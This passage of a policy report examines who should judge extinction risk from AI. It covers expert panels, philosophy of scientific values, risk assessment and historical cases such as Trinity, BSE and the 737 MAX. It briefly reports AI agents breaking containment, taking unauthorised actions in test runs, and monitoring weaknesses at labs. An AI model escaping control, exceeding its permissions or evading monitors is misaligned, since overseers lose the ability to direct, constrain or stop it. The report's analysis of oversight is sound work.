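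Part of the seemingly sharp change from February comes from different definitions. Bengio and colleagues consider control lost only when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Under the UN brief's definition, control is lost when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI managed to quarantine its main model, so the incident falls well short of the first definition but comes much closer to meeting the second.

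The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the European Union's scientific panel in June 2026. Every EU country has one to three members on the panel, which focuses on general-purpose AI, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Unlike the other two bodies, the panel can prompt official action. A majority of its members can formally alert the AI Office to a risk, and a third can ask the Commission to request documents from a company, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether an alert calls for action.

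The EU panel has published less about loss of control than the others. When it met on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on the subject, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had already helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken containment.

### The climate panel as a model

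The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They nominate most of its authors and approve the summary of each report line by line, though the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying science. A government finds it hard to dismiss a sentence it has approved. The drawback is that diplomats bargain over the text. In 2014 they removed from one summary the charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report.

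None of the three AI panels needs governments to approve its findings. This makes the findings quicker to publish and harder to water down, but also easier to ignore. Line-by-line approval would work badly for extinction risk, because the United States and China, where companies develop nearly all the leading models, could each hold up any sentence they disliked. It would be better to let the scientists decide the text and require each government to respond publicly.

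The AI panels could usefully copy the IPCC's vocabulary. The IPCC uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%, and it separately rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts" believe AI could cause extinction, which could mean a few people or half the field. Ministers would learn more from a confidence rating, even where nobody could give a probability.

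### What the panels can't see

IPCC assessments take five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. Even an annual report dates quickly. News of Claude's break-ins made part of Bengio and colleagues' February findings out of date within months. The UN panel produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, and its brief about two months after the Hugging Face incident. But it issued the brief as an unedited advance version, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027 (UN, 2026).

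Access is a harder problem than speed. The panels mostly review other people's research, and the UN panel noted that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Members of the EU panel may take part in evaluating models under the AI Act, but the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three campaign groups complained in November that the most demanding duties still rested on what companies declared about themselves.

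A university post doesn't make someone independent of the industry. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Companies also produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so academics who want to study the best systems often need a company's cooperation.

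The UN panel's donors are three governments and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, but some of its members have worked in industry. Joëlle Barral has led research at Google DeepMind, and Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. The EU panel's rules are stricter. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. That rule doesn't cover campaign groups, and Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, has been executive director of The Future Society, one of the three groups that wrote November's letter. Banning people with either kind of experience would exclude many who know the subject best, so publishing members' interests is more practical.

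Whoever chooses a panel's members also influences its answer. The UN panel covers farming, education and children's rights as well as safety, so only some of its members specialise in loss of control. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't assess one possible route to extinction. A panel made up only of alignment researchers would know more about loss of control, but would probably start out more worried than AI researchers in general.

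### Choosing between experts who disagree

An official who can't check the science still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

Goldman thought a listener could learn something from how well each side answers the other, even without understanding every premise, though a smooth reply may only show that the speaker is practised at debating. A minister can follow much of the AI dispute without technical training. For example, a minister can see that the worried experts explain in detail how a system might acquire the wrong goal, but are vague about how everyone would then die, and that sceptics who rely on monitoring need to answer METR's finding of weaknesses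 in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an official starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question, and each expert is right 60% of the time. Each independent expert who says yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three such experts raise the probability from 50% to 77%. If two of the three are only repeating the first, the probability rises only to 60%.

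The expert panels overlap. Bengio leads two of them. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. Charlotte Stix, whom the University of Cambridge names as a member of the EU panel, helped to write that report. The UN panel also cites the report for several of its own main points, including the evidence dilemma. When the panels agree, a government therefore has less than three separate confirmations. Agreement between people who usually disagree is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject the extinction estimates but take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and an official learns more from that than from another safety researcher's signature.

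Credentials don't settle the dispute either. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who has called fears that AI threatens humanity preposterous. They won it for their work on neural networks, and none of them is an authority on whether scattered survivors could outlast a pandemic. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND is better qualified to judge that.

People's financial interests are a reason to check their claims more carefully. Jensen Huang sells chips, and LeCun worked for Meta for years while dismissing the danger. Safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, which makes it easier to believe he is sincere but doesn't show that his 10% estimate is right.

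Goldman used eclipses to show how laypeople can judge an expert's track record. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anybody can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. People who expected fast AI progress have been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. Researchers also warned for years that agents might get round their controls in pursuit of unintended goals, and in 2026 some did. But nobody has a track record on extinction, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament there was no significant link between accuracy on the questions settled so far and views about long-term risk.

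By Goldman's tests, officials have good reason to believe the worried experts about how fast AI is progressing and how weak present safeguards are. They have less reason to trust either side on whether a loss of control would kill everyone. Hinton was right about neural networks, but that is not a good enough reason to defer to him on this question.

### Can scientists leave values out?

Even experts who agreed on all the evidence might disagree about what to conclude from it. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more certainty that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had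 no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. (Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly put the acceptable risk at about three in a million.)

The EU panel's voting rules reflect a judgement of the kind Rudner described. A formal alert needs votes from 31 of the 60 members, while a request for documents needs only 20. The European Commission (2025) justified the higher threshold by citing an alert's possible consequences for the company concerned. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might have required only 20 votes for both.

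Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act, because the same finding may serve several decisions and a scientist can't know them all in advance. A 97% chance that a vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for animals but not for children. Similarly, a 97% chance that a model can't escape its test environment might justify further experiments with safeguards but not a public release.

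Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 97% has accepted the hypothesis that 97% is the right figure, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that being 97% confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right, but his proposal has a more practical problem, which Heather Douglas described in 2000.

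Douglas examined studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists counted tumours on slides of rats' livers. They got different counts from the same slides because some cases were borderline. A pathologist who calls borderline cases malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. This choice affects the probability that scientists later report, so pathologists have already made a value judgement before Jeffrey's division of labour begins.

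People who test AI make similar choices. In AISI's accident, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If two more runs had been ambiguous, counting them would have raised the figure to about 10%. Testers also have to decide whether an agent that gave a false answer was deceiving them or was mistaken.

Douglas's solution is to let scientists use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. A researcher can demand more tests because an escaped model could be catastrophic, but can't treat the appeal of a pause as evidence that the model is dangerous, or the economy's need for the model as evidence that it is safe.

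The philosopher Gregor Betz objected in 2013 that scientists can avoid most of these choices by hedging. Testers could report that between 8% and 10% of runs went wrong and let readers decide how to count the doubtful ones. This works well when the range is narrow. For extinction from AI, a range that included every serious expert's estimate would run from almost zero to more than 50%, and a minister would learn very little from it. To give a more useful estimate, scientists have to use their judgement, and Douglas's rule then at least requires them not to treat their hopes as evidence.

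### Dividing the work

American regulators faced this problem with toxic chemicals. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, separated risk assessment from risk management. Assessors establish whether a substance is harmful, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of it people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. Managers then decide what to do, considering costs, technology and politics.

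For AI, assessors would ask what a model can do, how the danger grows with its abilities, and what access people give it. Managers would decide whether to license the model. The table shows how this division applies to the question "Is the risk acceptable?"

| Part of the question | What kind of question it is | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model evade monitoring, and how often does it break its limits? | Technical | Testers |
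| Will present safeguards work on much stronger systems? | Technical, but nobody has good evidence yet | Researchers, with a confidence rating |
| How likely is extinction, and how far would a measure reduce the risk? | Factual, but the answers rest on judgement | A range of experts, who give their reasons |
| What would a delay cost in lost treatments and income? | Technical, with disputed assumptions | Economists and doctors |
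| How much should future generations count? | Value judgement | Elected officials |
| How many false alarms are worth one avoided catastrophe? | Value judgement | Elected officials |
| May a few companies expose everyone else to the danger? | Value judgement | Elected officials |

Ethicists can help with the last three rows. The EU has a separate body for this, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, which published *The next phase of artificial intelligence* in November 2026. Ethicists can show what follows from caring about future people, but they shouldn't have the final say, because voters didn't choose them and can't remove them.

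The division is hardest to maintain in the third row. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at 0.1% and an equally respected one puts it at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, while the geometric average (the square root of their product) is 1%. The ordinary average is right if the official thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. Some forecasters prefer methods closer to the geometric average because these have often been more accurate on ordinary questions. On the earlier assumptions, a year's delay that removed a tenth of the risk would break even at a risk of about 3.2%, so it looks worthwhile under the ordinary average but not under the geometric one. An adviser who gave the official only one of these averages would largely have made the decision.

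The National Research Council knew that the line between assessing and managing risk was blurred. It identified dozens of points in the assessment of chemicals where scientific knowledge was insufficient and assessors had to choose an assumption, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick an assumption to suit a particular result. It didn't want separate organisations for assessment and management, because the two groups need to talk to each other.

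AI has no agreed guidelines of this kind. A government could publish rules on how its advisers should treat an inconclusive test, a model that may have recognised the test, or experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold. Scientists would draft the rules, because a bad rule could hide a real danger, and elected officials would approve them, because each rule makes either false alarms or missed dangers more common. Bengio and colleagues describe the lack of a threshold at which a model is "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation", and such rules could help to fill this gap. Testers can measure a model's abilities, but choosing the likelihood that warrants mandatory mitigation is a political decision.

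Scientists and politicians sometimes take on each other's role. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio was calling for licences for frontier AI two days after the UN panel published its brief. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Bengio is entitled to an opinion on licensing, but as a scientist he has much more authority on the danger than on the remedy, and ministers should treat his views on the two differently.

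Politicians also overstep when they make factual claims that winning an election doesn't qualify them to settle. Kanishka Narayan did this when he said that a path to extinction required severe "logical loops", as did Donald Trump when he called the danger a hoax. An elected government may decide that a 1% risk is worth taking for AI's benefits, but if it says the risk is only 1%, it should name the experts behind that estimate and publish their reasons.

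## What do earlier cases show about who should judge a remote catastrophe?

Governments had to decide whom to trust about unlikely disasters long before frontier AI existed. Four well-known cases are the first atomic bomb test, the particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, mad cow disease in Britain, and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each case, the people who assessed the danger worked for, or were chosen by, an organisation with a stake in the answer. They were right about the bomb and the colliders, and wrong about the cattle disease and the aircraft.

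### The Trinity test, 1945

In 1942 about eight physicists were discussing at Berkeley how an atomic bomb might work when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, worked out that such a fire was "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then had Emil Konopinski do a fuller calculation.

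Such a fire spreads only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the losses were always greater, even when they exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their surviving report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, though Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter beforehand.

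In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Konopinski's calculation gives no probability, so it is hard to see where the figure came from. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and later that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". But Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*,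 finds no sign that Compton ever corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity.

If Compton did set a limit, he did so in secret, on behalf of everyone alive. Only people inside the project could object, and the report stayed classified until 1973. The project also had a deadline, because, as *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains, a delay would have sent the American president into the Potsdam negotiations without knowing whether the bomb worked. Germany had already surrendered, so the original reason for taking risks, the fear of a Nazi bomb, no longer applied.

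The atmosphere didn't burn, and later work supported the calculation. After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the weapons laboratory at Livermore simulated a 375-megaton explosion. Even with the assumption that nitrogen fused far more readily than experiments showed, the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) called a self-sustaining fire "completely impossible". Livermore had an interest in that answer, but by then the original report was public, so other physicists could check it.

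Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts Trinity with AI in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that the bomb's physicists calculated the risk and found it tiny, whereas leading AI scientists say there is no technical way in sight to control systems more intelligent than people. Not every AI scientist agrees, but Browne is right that nobody has done an equivalent calculation for AI, which has no trusted theory to base one on.

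### Particle colliders, 1999 to 2008

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Wit Busza and three other physicists were asked to review the danger after the public became concerned. A second review came from a group that included physicists at CERN, the European laboratory planning a similar experiment.

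Both groups had theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. They also calculated upper limits on the risk from the fact that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Busza's group gave several limits for ten years of operation, and described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) puts the same limit at 1 in 5,000. After Kent objected, Busza's group refined the calculation, which lowered the limit tenfold. They also withdrew the reassuring description and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

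Kent multiplied the limits by a world population of 6 billion to find how many expected deaths each allowed. The weakest revised limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. The second group's main limit, 2 in 100 million, allowed 120. That group had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit works out to 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 100% over 500 million years, so it did not rule out the collider destroying the Earth within that time.

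Nobody expected 60,000 deaths. An upper limit shows only that the risk is no larger than a certain figure, and the true risk could be zero. Busza's group thought the theoretical arguments were convincing on their own. But a laboratory that offers a limit as reassurance has to explain why that limit is low enough. Kent calculated that to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even ignoring future generations, the risk would have to be below about 1 in a million billion per year. That is a billion times stricter than the weakest revised limit. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

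#### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported one.

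Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The second group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Even excellent physicists leave things out. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

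RHIC's safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed five years after the collider started running. It did not account for the fact that people can only look back on a past they survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion was right.

By 2008 the main fear was that CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who worked at CERN, answered with three arguments. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet,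 or black holes like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Arguments from the same two physicists are unlikely to be fully independent, but relying on three is still much safer than relying on one.

Ord and colleagues thought this was still not enough. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They said nobody had justified a figure that low. Yet in their example of the one-in-a-billion report, they had treated 0.1% as reasonable, which is below that limit. Assessors can use their method to find where an assessment is weak, but not to work out the chance of disaster given a flaw.

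*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. It argues that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends almost entirely on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, though a wrong assessment wouldn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

Outsiders could read and criticise these reviews, but they couldn't stop the experiments. Kent's criticism changed what the reviewers wrote, but not the decision to start RHIC. In 2008, a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the science. Both colliders have run for years without harm.

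The possibility of a flawed argument matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny. If an AI company puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is wrong and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. The same doubt hardly changes an estimate of 10%, and could lower it as easily as raise it. Doubt about the argument therefore weakens confident reassurance about AI much more than it strengthens Hinton's warning.

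### BSE in Britain, 1986 to 1996

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. Cattle were catching this fatal brain disease from feed containing the remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on it. They were distinguished, but none specialised in this family of diseases. They reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote.

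Southwood's group had almost no direct evidence. They relied heavily on experience with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, because people had eaten sheep for two centuries without apparent harm. They assumed that BSE had come from scrapie and would behave the same way. They had to choose a reference class, and they chose the wrong one. But they warned that if they were mistaken, the implications would be "extremely serious".

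Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance and largely forgot the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds, said publicly that people could catch the disease, and a Commons committee dismissed him as out of touch with the real world. He was right that people could catch it, though he forecast far too many deaths. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, another fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

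The three-member BSE Inquiry, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, examined what had gone wrong. Its terms required it to take account of "the state of knowledge at the time", which gave officials some protection from hindsight. In October 2000, it reported that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed that the risk was remote, but they were so anxious to prevent panic that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry judged a mistake. It also criticised Southwood's group for not explaining the basis of some of its conclusions. In a debate on the findings, an MP complained that the official line "did not recognise the possible validity of any other" view (Hansard, 2001).

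The reassurance also weakened the government's precautions. In 1989 ministers had banned the most dangerous cattle organs from human food, which went further than Southwood's group had recommended. But officials didn't properly explain the possible danger to the people enforcing the ban, and some slaughterhouses removed the organs carelessly.

BSE resembles AI in one important way, because people who ate infected meat didn't fall ill for years. A government that waited for the first human case would have acted too late for many of them. But with BSE, ministers had full power over what farmers fed to cattle and what butchers sold, and they knew which measures would help. Britain's current advisers are also less reassuring than Southwood's group, as AISI's letter to Burnham shows.

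### The Boeing 737 MAX

No aircraft can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

When Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept the design and removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

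On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

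After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was meant to supervise. Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of it rests on Boeing's and the FAA's own records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the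 main causes. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were flawed.

The committee wanted "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose critical systems. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. The FAA still delegated work to Boeing, though. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts, and the FAA capped production. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the certificates that individual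 aircraft need before delivery.

AI companies have even more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA could take back the power it delegated to Boeing, but no British or American regulator has the power to certify a frontier model. After the crashes, investigators could recover the flight recorders and correct the fault, which nobody could do after an extinction.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who judged | What they had to go on | Who could object | What happened |
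|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Physicists on the bomb project | A calculation from known physics | Only people inside the secret project | The atmosphere did not ignite |
| Colliders | Physicists, some from the laboratories concerned | Theory, and the survival of the Moon and stars | Anyone, but without power to stop the experiments | No harm; reviewers corrected flaws in the safety case |
| BSE | Scientists whom the government had chosen | An analogy with sheep disease | Outside scientists, whom officials mostly ignored | 178 deaths in Britain |
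| 737 MAX | Boeing employees and the FAA | Tests, and assumptions about how pilots would react | FAA and Boeing engineers, and foreign regulators | Two crashes and 346 deaths |

These cases show how assessments can go wrong, but not how often. Even if the four cases had been picked at random, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But this report includes them because they are famous, and few people remember the many routine assessments that were correct.

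The kind of evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as who judged the risk. The physicists could rely on well-tested laws and billions of years of collisions. Southwood's group had to guess how an unfamiliar disease would behave, and Boeing guessed how pilots would respond to an unfamiliar fault. Assessing extinction risk from AI is more like the last two cases, because it depends on how systems that don't yet exist would behave. That is a reason to be wary of AI companies' assessments of their own models, even if their staff are as able and sincere as the physicists at Los Alamos.

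Boeing's engineers knew more about MCAS than anyone at the FAA, so the 737 MAX supports using a company's knowledge but not letting the company decide whether its product is safe. Deadlines are a problem as well as commercial pressure. The Trinity physicists had no product to sell, but like Boeing they had a date to meet. AI companies face both commercial pressure and deadlines.

Academics helped most when they were free to criticise. Kent had no role in the collider reviews, but he improved them because he could read the calculations. An academic in the same position today couldn't check the evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Southwood's group had academic credentials too, but not in the right subject, and their caveats had little effect once ministers had a reassuring sentence to quote. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should assess the risk objectively while another tries to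 demonstrate a danger, and that the two should repeatedly criticise each other's work. This would suit AI well, provided both teams could see the companies' records.

Officials need both expertise and power. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it didn't understand MCAS well enough to see why it should. AISI has expertise but no power. Even a body with both could fail, as the FAA did after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the danger and let the aircraft keep flying.
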